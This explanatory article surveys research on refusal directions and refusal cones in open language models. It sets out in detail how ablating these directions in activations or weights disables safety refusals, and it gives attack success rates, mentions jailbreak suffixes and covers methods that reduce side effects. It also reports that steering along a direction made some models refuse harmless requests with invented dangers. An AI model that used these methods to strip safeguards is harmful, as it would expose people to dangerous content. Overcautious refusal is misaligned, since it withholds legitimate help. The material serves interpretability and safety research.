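# Low-rank and subspace structure of safety behaviour in language models: refusal cones, null-space constraints and low-rank safety patches

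## What is a refusal direction, and what did the first experiments show?

Companies that release large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as a request to write a blackmail letter. The refusal usually begins with a stock phrase like "I cannot". Since 2024 researchers have found that much of this behaviour depends on a small part of the model. Changing a few directions in its internal activity, or a few components of its weights, can turn many refusals into answers and answers into refusals. This makes the safeguard easy to damage, on purpose or by accident, when somebody retrains the model for another use. It also gives developers a small target to monitor, reinforce and repair.

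The central idea in this research is the refusal direction, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that makes a model more likely to refuse when researchers add it to the model's internal state and less likely when they remove it. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. People now use the paper's title as shorthand for a broader claim than its experiments support.

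### Activations, the residual stream and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a few thousand numbers long in most of the models discussed here, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a contribution and adds it on:

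x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

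Most of the arithmetic in the attention and MLP parts is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The "8B" or "70B" in a model's name is its number of weights in billions. Activations, by contrast, differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher can intervene on the activations while the model is running or change the weights permanently.

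### How training produces refusals

The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. It may well continue a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. One common method uses example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Another, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one that raters preferred, to make refusals more likely than harmful answers and helpful answers more likely than needless refusals.

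A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose marker tokens show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The few template tokens after the request are a convenient place to look for the origin of a refusal, because by then the model has processed the whole request but not yet started its reply. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at these tokens. They also found that models in the same family tend to begin refusals with the same few words, so the probabilities for the first token of the reply give a fair estimate of whether the model will refuse.

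### Directions, subspaces and low-rank matrices

A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. Researchers usually scale it to length 1, so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, and call it r. The amount of r in an activation x is rᵀx, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing rᵀx by the length of x gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to orthogonal, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates that two directions are related, though far from identical.

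Several directions v₁, …, vₖ span a subspace, which is the set of all sums c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ in which the coefficients may be positive or negative. The projection of an activation x onto a subspace is the part of x that lies in that subspace. For a single unit-length direction r, the projection is r rᵀx. For a larger subspace, it is QQᵀx, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

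Matrices have a related notion of size. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. A matrix of rank 1 has the form uvᵀ, and whatever vector it receives, its output points along u. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix W into pieces of this kind:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero, and keeping only the k largest terms gives the closest rank-k approximation to W.

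The null space is useful for changing one aspect of a model without affecting others. If the columns of a matrix K are a set of activations, for instance from harmless prompts, the null space of the set contains every vector v for which vᵀK = 0. If each row of a weight change ΔW lies in this null space, then ΔW K = 0, so the altered matrix gives exactly the same output as before on every activation in K.

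Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices whose product they added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

For a change of rank k, B has k columns and A has k rows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 inputs or outputs and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 update trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, BA can be added to W₀ without slowing the model down.

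Hu and colleagues chose this form because they suspected that the changes a model needs for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank". For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they reported that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tested, such as summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries. The full rank would have been as high as 12,288. Whether a rank this low is also enough for safety behaviour has to be tested separately.

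### Finding a direction, adding it and taking it out

The simplest recipe for a candidate refusal direction needs two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. At a chosen layer and token position, the difference-in-means direction is

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual prompts within each set, such as topic or length, and leaves the differences between the sets. The length of d is the distance between the two averages. Scaling d to length 1 gives r.

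Two interventions then test whether the model makes use of r. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α pushes the activation towards the harmful average and a negative α pushes it away. Directional ablation removes whatever amount of r the activation contains:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

As an example, suppose an activation has only three entries, x = (5, 5, 2), and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The amount of r in x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7. The part of x along r is 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0), and subtracting it leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The amount of r in x′ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 0. The third entry is unchanged because r is zero there. Steering x with α = 2 would give (6.2, 6.6, 2) and raise the amount of r from 7 to 9.

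Ablation removes only as much of r as an activation contains, while steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose a harmless prompt produces the activation (1, −0.5, 2), which contains only 0.2 of r. Ablation removes that 0.2 and changes almost nothing. Steering with α = −7, which would do the same job as ablation on the first activation, turns this one into (−3.2, −6.1, 2), far from anything the model normally produces. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods in Meta's Llama-3 8B using cross-entropy loss, which here measures how poorly the altered model predicted text that the original had written in reply to harmless instructions. The loss was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 when they subtracted the direction instead.

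### The experiments of 2024

Arditi and colleagues presented their results at NeurIPS 2024. They tested thirteen open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. The developers of Qwen and Yi had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, and those of Gemma and the Llama models had used preference optimisation, so the result did not depend on a single method of safety training. All thirteen models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, and newer versions have since replaced them.

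For each model, the team computed the two averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the request. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction, and the team used 32 further instructions of each kind to pick one per model. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability of refusal on harmful instructions. Adding the direction also had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those instructions nearly unchanged. They excluded the last layers, where a direction might only block the particular words that begin refusals.

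In Llama-3 8B, ablating the refusal direction reduced the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that a trained classifier rated safe from 0.97 to 0.15. The altered model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked, which suggests that the ablation had not simply made certain words unavailable.

The effect varied a good deal between model families. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the share that Qwen 7B answered rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B rose from 0.0% to 22.6%, and Llama-2 70B only to 4.4%. For this comparison the team wrote the removal into the weights as a low-rank edit, which is mathematically equivalent. The Llama 2 models ran with their default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, which in their case contains safety guidelines. When the team tried twelve different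 system prompts, the altered Llama-2 7B answered an average of 30.0% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. The altered Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. So something in how Llama 2 responds to written instructions could keep it refusing after the direction was removed. Giving Llama 2's guidelines to the altered Qwen models made little difference, and the team did not explain the discrepancy.

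Adding the direction also made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions that they would normally answer, though the strength of the effect again varied between models. Some refusals came with invented reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. At the selection stage, the team measured the effect as the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a reply opens with a refusal word and the probability that it does not. With the direction added, the average over harmless instructions was 7.68 for Llama-3 8B, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. For Llama-3 70B it was 0.13, barely better than even. The team had discarded every candidate direction with a figure below zero, so the fact that all thirteen figures are positive proves little.

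Two further observations suggest different answers to what the direction represents. In all four pairs of models compared, the base model already expressed the chat model's refusal direction strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones. Base models do not refuse, so the direction can hardly represent refusal in them. It looks more like a marker of harmful content that safety training later used. In Qwen 1.8B, however, the direction followed refusal when an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters and words that suppresses refusal, was appended to 128 harmful requests. The requests were still harmful, but the model stopped refusing, and the direction fell to about the level seen on harmless requests. This second result comes from one suffix in one small model.

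Later work suggests that the difference in means can mix two signals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and others, who extracted a harmfulness direction at the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusal) suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Arditi and colleagues had used "refusal direction" as a name for what the vector does, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no neat description.

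### The side effect on TruthfulQA

The team also checked whether ablation had simply broken the models, in which case the loss of refusals would be weak evidence about how refusal works. They ran the altered models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the changes were within the noise. Qwen 7B was the main exception, with a drop of 6.3 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K.

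By contrast, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions to which many people believe false answers, fell in all thirteen models, by between 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) and 5.9 points (Yi 6B). In Llama-3 8B it fell from 51.7 to 48.3. The benchmark has categories for conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that safety training covers. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered model called it "the eternal question" and offered possible motives for secrecy. Disputing a false premise and refusing a harmful request appear to depend partly on the same direction.

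Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same side effect in seven models, most of them from newer families. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers also trained directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the replies to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions suppressed refusal about as well, but TruthfulQA scores fell about 40% less on average. A good part of the damage therefore came from the particular vector that the averaging method produces. The trained directions still caused some damage, so the available evidence does not settle whether refusal and truthfulness can be fully separated.

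### Counting refusals

Two rates summarise most experiments on refusal:

attack success rate = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests tested

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested

Attack success rate needs to be reported alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Both rates depend on a judge, the procedure that sorts replies into answers and refusals.

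The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. This method makes errors in both directions. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B replied that no such evidence exists and explained why the Earth is round. Phrase matching counts this harmless reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. An altered Qwen 72B began with a stock refusal but then gave harmful content, and phrase matching counts that reply as a refusal.

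A classifier trained to recognise harmful content gets both cases right. The choice of judge can change the reported attack success rate considerably. For Llama-3 8B under ablation, the rate is 99% with phrase matching and 85% with the classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. With 100 test requests, the standard error on the lower figure is under four points, so chance does not explain the gap. Phrase matching checks for the absence of a refusal, while the classifier checks for the presence of harm, so attack success rates from papers that use different judges are not directly comparable.

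A harm classifier can't detect over-refusal, because it will rate a refusal to talk about yoga as safe. Phrase matching does detect such refusals, but it also flags a harmless letter of apology that contains "I'm sorry", which inflates the over-refusal rate. It deflates the rate when it misses a reply that changes the subject or asks for more details without using a phrase on the list. Classifiers trained to label refusals avoid most of these errors. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used one of these, WildGuard, for both harmful and harmless requests and compared its labels with those of human annotators. Wollschläger and colleagues scored attacks with a trained judge and induced refusals with phrase matching, so their two sets of results rest on different measures.

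The results also depend on how the test prompts were selected. Joad and colleagues built a test set in which the unaltered model refuses half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, so that an intervention could raise or lower either refusal rate. The 50% over-refusal rate before steering is therefore a result of how they built the test set and doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use.

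### Three claims in one phrase

To say that "a single direction" mediates refusal can mean any of the following:

- One direction is enough to change whether a model refuses.
- No other direction can do the same.
- The model represents refusal in one dimension.

A made-up example shows how these claims differ. A model has activations made of two numbers and refuses only when both exceed 3. Harmful prompts produce (4, 4) and harmless prompts produce (0, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 4). Removing that direction from a harmful activation leaves (0, 0), and the model answers. Adding (4, 4) to a harmless activation makes the model refuse, so the direction passes both tests. The direction of (2, 1) also passes both. Ablating it turns (4, 4) into (−0.8, 1.6), which the model answers, and adding four times (2, 1) to a harmless activation gives (8, 4), which it refuses. The model's rule needs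 two separate numbers, and many directions control it. Only the claim that one direction is enough holds here, and the two tests alone could not have shown that the other claims fail.

Arditi and colleagues ran those same two tests. Their results are strong evidence that one direction is enough to change refusal in thirteen models, though in some the change was partial. They described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that refusals largely disappear when the direction is removed. Other directions could be necessary in the same sense, just as a machine that needs two parts to run will stop if either is taken out.

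The team compared candidate directions to find the best one, not to count how many could control refusal, so their results don't rule out others. They called their work "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such a direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions and found more that pass both tests, including cones of them.

Refusal is one-dimensional if a single direction captures everything inside the model that distinguishes refused requests from answered ones. Averaging over a mixed set of harmful requests cannot test this, because the average is one vector however many dimensions the individual requests occupy. Joad and colleagues instead computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In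 Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to orthogonal. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way. Steering can therefore look one-dimensional in its effect on behaviour even when the underlying representation has more dimensions.

One could object that declining an impossible or incomplete request is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful one, and that the 2024 paper studied only refusals of harmful requests. The safety-related directions did resemble one another more than they resembled the other directions. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the impossible, incomplete and similar requests. The number of dimensions refusal has therefore depends partly on which behaviours count as refusal.

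## Is there one refusal direction, or a cone of them?

The experiments of 2024 do not establish how many directions control refusal, even if "refusal" means only the refusal of harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues specified what a refusal direction has to do and then searched activation space for vectors that do it, rather than computing a vector first and testing it afterwards. In every model they tested, they found continuous regions of such vectors, which they named concept cones. This is good evidence about which interventions change refusal, but weaker evidence about how refusal normally comes about, because a search can find vectors that work even though the model does not use them.

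### Searching for a direction by training

The search starts from two requirements:

- Monotonic scaling: adding αr to the activations should make refusal steadily more likely as α rises and less likely as it falls.
- Surgical ablation: ablating r should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, while its behaviour on harmless requests stays the same.

Arditi and colleagues had used similar conditions as filters, to choose among vectors they had already computed. Wollschläger and colleagues turned the conditions into a loss, a number that shrinks as a vector comes closer to meeting them. Gradient descent then starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts its entries so as to lower the loss. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss has three terms, each multiplied by a constant:

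loss = λ₁ × ablation loss + λ₂ × addition loss + λ₃ × retain loss

The ablation loss is the cross-entropy of an answer to a harmful request while r is ablated. It is low when the altered model gives that answer a high probability. The addition loss is the cross-entropy of a refusal in reply to a harmless request while r is added.

The retain loss penalises changes that ablation causes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. It measures these changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the probabilities with and without ablation are identical. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ablation changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

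The first two terms compare the model's replies with target replies. Models differ in how they phrase answers and refusals, so the team took the targets from the model under study. They used its difference-in-means direction to make it answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and recorded how those replies began. Training therefore favoured directions that reproduced effects the difference-in-means direction had already produced.

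A vector can cause refusals when added even if the model does not depend on it for its own refusals. When the team trained a direction for Llama 3 8B without the ablation loss, ablating it made the model answer only about 20% of harmful requests. When they included that loss, the figure was above 80%.

Across seven models (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5), ablating the trained directions gave attack success rates within 2.3 percentage points of those from ablating the difference-in-means directions. The training loss had no term for subtraction, yet subtracting the trained directions worked somewhat better on average than subtracting the difference-in-means directions.

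The side effects differed more. Ablating the trained directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average than ablating the difference-in-means directions, but this advantage varied widely between models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction ablated and to 67.9 with the trained one, a 61% smaller drop. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the drop was only 10% smaller, a difference of 0.3 points. Ablating either kind of direction changed scores by less than three points on each of three other tests, which covered science questions, arithmetic and general knowledge.

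When used to strengthen refusal, the trained directions also gave a slightly better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The researchers added each direction in Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths and counted refusals on SORRY-Bench, which contains harmful requests, and XSTest, which they used for harmless requests that look harmful. At equal rates of over-refusal, the trained direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests.

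The trained direction and the difference-in-means direction have different side effects, but they could still lie close together if both are imperfect estimates of one underlying direction. To show that refusal has more than one dimension, researchers need to find directions that are far apart.

### What a cone is

Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N as a basis. The cone they generate is

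{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0}

The subspace that the basis vectors span has the same formula, but its coefficients can also be negative. With one basis vector, the cone is a ray from the origin and the subspace is the whole line. With two, the cone is a quarter of a plane. In general, an N-dimensional cone fills 1/2ᴺ of its subspace, so a five-dimensional cone fills 1/32. Any two vectors in the cone are at most 90 degrees apart, because their dot product is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive.

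Wollschläger and colleagues call a cone a concept cone for refusal if every vector in it meets both requirements. No subspace can qualify, because a subspace that contains r also contains −r, and if adding r makes refusal more likely, adding −r makes it less likely. Combinations with mixed signs can also fail, since if b₁ and b₂ increase refusal equally, their effects cancel in b₁ − b₂.

Ablating r has the same effect as ablating −r, because ablation subtracts r rᵀx from the activation x, and (−r)(−r)ᵀ = r rᵀ. But the relative signs of the coefficients in a combination of basis vectors still matter. Let the basis be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a harmful request produce the activation x = (3, 1). The direction (1, 1)/√2 lies in the middle of the cone. Its dot product with x is (3 + 1)/√2, so the part of x along it is (2, 2), and ablation leaves (1, −1). The direction (1, −1)/√2 lies in the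 same plane but outside the cone. The part of x along it is (1, −1), and ablation leaves (2, 2).

Suppose the tendency to refuse is the sum of the two entries, which starts at 4. Ablating the direction inside the cone reduces the sum to 0, while ablating the direction outside it leaves the sum at 4. Ablating the whole plane sets both entries to 0.

Ablating one direction from a cone is therefore a much smaller intervention than ablating the whole subspace that contains the cone. The main experiments with cones ablated one vector at a time. A four-dimensional cone gives a four-dimensional range of choices for the one direction to remove, so stopping refusal doesn't require removing four directions.

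### Cones of up to five dimensions

To find a cone, the researchers trained all its basis vectors together. At each step they drew random vectors from the cone, computed the three losses on both these and the basis vectors, adjusted the basis to lower the total, and made the basis vectors perpendicular again. They included the basis vectors in the loss because these form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to degrade first.

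To test each finished cone, the team drew 256 new vectors from it, ablated each one separately, and measured the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. They reported cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

Five is the highest dimension at which Wollschläger and colleagues still found mostly effective directions. By the formal definition, every vector in a concept cone has to work, but they set no minimum success rate for the weakest of their 256 samples. As the dimension rose, the weakest sample became much weaker, so a growing share of each cone had little effect on refusal. Even if all 256 samples had worked, up to about 1.2% of the cone could still have failed, at 95% confidence.

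Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest samples deteriorated faster in the smaller models, and the 14B model appeared to support cones of higher dimension than the 1.5B model. The proposed explanation is that the larger model has more room for distinct directions, since each of its activations has 5,120 entries, compared with 1,536 in the smaller one. But larger models also have more layers and are more capable, and a comparison of four models from one family can't separate these possible causes.

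Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. Nearly all the sampled vectors made Qwen 2.5 models refuse harmless requests when added to the models' activations. This held even for cones whose weakest samples had little effect when ablated.

The researchers examined Gemma 2 2B most closely. For each harmful request, they sampled several directions from a cone and kept the result from the most effective one. Measured this way, the success rate rose as the cone went from one dimension to four and then stopped rising. They concluded that the model probably has no refusal cone of higher dimension, though a better search might find one that theirs missed.

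Trying several directions gives several chances of success, so the team compared the four-dimensional cone with a control that ablated a single trained direction and generated the same number of replies with some randomness in word choice. Varying the direction worked better than varying the words when there were few attempts, but with many attempts the randomness dominated and the advantage disappeared. Different directions in the cone seem to work on somewhat different requests, although this result too comes from one small model.

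### Could a single direction produce a cone?

The addition test can't show how many dimensions refusal has, because even a one-dimensional mechanism can produce a cone of directions that induce refusal when added. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along a unit vector w exceeds some threshold. Adding αr, with α positive, changes that component by α wᵀr, so every vector r with a positive wᵀr makes refusal more likely. These vectors fill half of activation space, which contains cones of any dimension up to that of the space itself.

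Ablation is more demanding. In the simplest case, a harmful request produces an activation that is a multiple of w, say x = tw. Let c be the cosine similarity between w and a unit vector r. Ablating r leaves

wᵀ(x − r rᵀx) = t − tc² = t(1 − c²)

If w lies at the center of an N-dimensional cone, its cosine with each basis vector is 1/√N. Ablating one basis vector then leaves 1 − 1/N of the refusal signal.

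| Dimension of the cone | Cosine of w with each basis vector | Share of the signal left after ablating one basis vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 80% |

If a moderate drop takes the signal below the threshold, the model passes the tests above for a cone of several dimensions. The vectors at the edges fail first, they fail more badly as the cone's dimension rises, and adding any vector from the cone still causes refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues observed all three patterns in real models.

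The imaginary model shows that a cone is compatible with a single underlying direction, though it is far simpler than a transformer, where ablation acts at many layers and activations contain much besides refusal. Showing that there is more than one underlying direction would require finding directions that suppress refusal without reducing one another's signal.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

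Perpendicular vectors may seem to settle the matter. If rᵀv = 0, then removing v from an activation leaves the amount of r exactly as it was:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx

This holds only at the point of ablation. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to what is left. Suppose an activation is x = (1, 1), and a unit in a later layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and adds the result to the second entry. Without ablation, the unit computes 1, and the second entry rises to 2. Ablating the first direction leaves (0, 1), so the unit computes 0 and the second entry stays at 1. The ablation has therefore lowered the final value of the second entry from 2 to 1, although the two directions are perpendicular.

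Wollschläger and colleagues looked for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction constrained to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful requests, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer. Ablating the trained direction reduced the expression of the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and the reverse also held. They found the same influence in two other models on a larger set of requests. Ablating a perpendicular direction can therefore suppress refusal by weakening the difference-in-means direction in later layers, in which case the two directions belong to one mechanism.

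### Representational independence

The researchers responded with a stricter criterion, representational independence. Write x for the activation at some layer in a normal run, x₋ᵥ for the activation at the same layer when v is ablated, and x₋ᵣ for the activation when r is ablated. The directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

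In the ablated runs, each layer receives activations that have already lost the direction, so the comparison includes the indirect effects of earlier layers. To search for such pairs, the team added a fourth term to the loss, averaged over layers:

independence loss = (cos(x, r) − cos(x₋ᵥ, r))² + (cos(x, v) − cos(x₋ᵣ, v))²

The pair from the previous example fails this test. Cosine similarity also depends on the rest of the activation, so we add a third entry of 10 to the vector to represent everything unrelated. The normal run ends at (1, 2, 10), whose cosine with the second direction is 2/√105, or 0.195. Ablating the first direction changes the endpoint to (0, 1, 10) and the cosine to 1/√101, or 0.100. The squared difference is about 0.009. Ablating the second direction barely changes the cosine with the first, from 0.098 to 0.100, so nearly all of the penalty comes from ablating the first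 direction.

Using this loss, the researchers found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that was nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and still suppressed refusal when ablated. They continued the search in several models, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and all earlier new ones. These directions had a clearly larger effect than random vectors, but the attack success rate fell as the list grew.

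They then ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The success rate rose with each direction added and, with four or more, exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction alone, though further directions added little. If the directions had all controlled the same mechanism, ablating a second should have added little to ablating the first. As a control, they also ablated several difference-in-means directions from different layers together, which brought no improvement.

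The test for representational independence partly addresses the problem raised by the one-dimensional model. If the refusal signal were only the component along the difference-in-means direction, any other direction that reduced the signal would fail this test.

### Do the directions correspond to mechanisms?

Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Several directions can each change refusal, but concluding that the model uses them to refuse requires further assumptions, some of which are open to doubt.

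The training targets all came from the difference-in-means direction. The team acknowledged that sharing targets may limit how distinct the discovered mechanisms can be. The search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply. We can also learn little from the similarity of the directions' effects, because the loss rewarded that similarity.

The measure of independence has gaps. Cosine similarity can change just because an unrelated part of the activation grew or shrank. The main measurements cover only the prompt's last token, but attention can carry information forward from any earlier token. An appendix describes the training penalty more broadly, as an average over the prompt's tokens. However, the penalty leaves out the final tenth of the layers because requiring independence there constrained the model's output too much. Two directions could therefore pass the test and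 still affect each other close to the output.

They could also both feed into a third direction that nobody measured. Suppose the model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 4, and each signal has a value of 3. Ablating either signal leaves the other at 3, so the directions are independent in the intended sense. Ablating either one also stops the refusal, though requests with a stronger signal might require ablating both. Joint ablation would then work better than single ablation, as it did in Gemma 2 2B, even though the model makes one decision from one sum. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on whether we count the decision or the inputs, and representational independence concerns only the inputs.

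Wollschläger and colleagues mention two possible reasons why success declines with each new direction. The model may have only a few independent directions, or each added constraint may make the search harder. Results also varied a lot between training runs, so the team trained several candidates for each new direction and kept the best. Because of this variation, the number of directions found is a poor estimate of the number of mechanisms in the model.

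A more basic worry is that optimisation can find a direction that changes the model's behaviour even though the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in experiments that replace part of an activation with its value from another prompt. The direction found is the sum of two perpendicular directions. The activation's value along the "disconnected" direction differs between the two kinds of prompt being compared, but later parts of the model don't use it. Its value along the "dormant" direction could change the output, but is normally the same for both kinds of prompt. Replacing the value along their sum changes the output, so the sum appears to control the behaviour although neither direction normally plays a part in it.

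The same arithmetic applies to ablation. Suppose the first entry of an activation is disconnected and the second is dormant. Harmful requests produce (4, 0), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and refusal comes from some other part of the activation. A second entry below −1 would switch refusal off, but ordinary prompts never produce one. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 turns (4, 0) into (2, −2), which switches refusal off, and leaves harmless activations at (0, 0). The ablation appears to remove refusal without side effects, so such a vector, if one existed, would score well on the objective that gradient descent optimises.

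Refusal directions may be less exposed to this problem because researchers look for them in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found their clearest cases inside MLP layers, where many directions are disconnected because the matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream ignores them. They argued that subspaces of the residual stream itself are less prone to the illusion. In a task about completing a sentence with the right name, they identified a residual-stream direction and confirmed it with separate experiments on how the model computes and uses it. Comparable evidence for each member of a refusal cone would be much stronger than a high success rate under ablation.

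Steering tests have a related weakness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that many different vectors have the same effect when added to an activation. For small changes, adding αv shifts the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. Adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v leaves this shift unchanged, so we cannot distinguish v from v + v₀ by behaviour alone.

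They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, but not on refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector hardly changed its effect. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in the Llama model and 0.13 in the Qwen model, both below 0.2, a common threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The pairs had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

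The mathematical argument is sound for small additions, but the experiments are less decisive. The random vectors had length 1, which is a minor change if the steering vector was much longer. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions may also give similar scores because neither changed the trait much. The argument also covers only addition. Under ablation, the amount removed depends on the activation, so v and v + v₀ need not have equal effects. The ablation results for cones are therefore more informative than the results for induced refusals.

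Wollschläger and colleagues offered some evidence that prompts can influence these directions. Optimised inputs could reduce a model's expression of one independent direction and also suppress some refusals.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the cone experiments all date from 2024. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, repeated the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The workshop paper also introduced a faster way to find a refusal subspace. The method trains a classifier to separate activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then extracts the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

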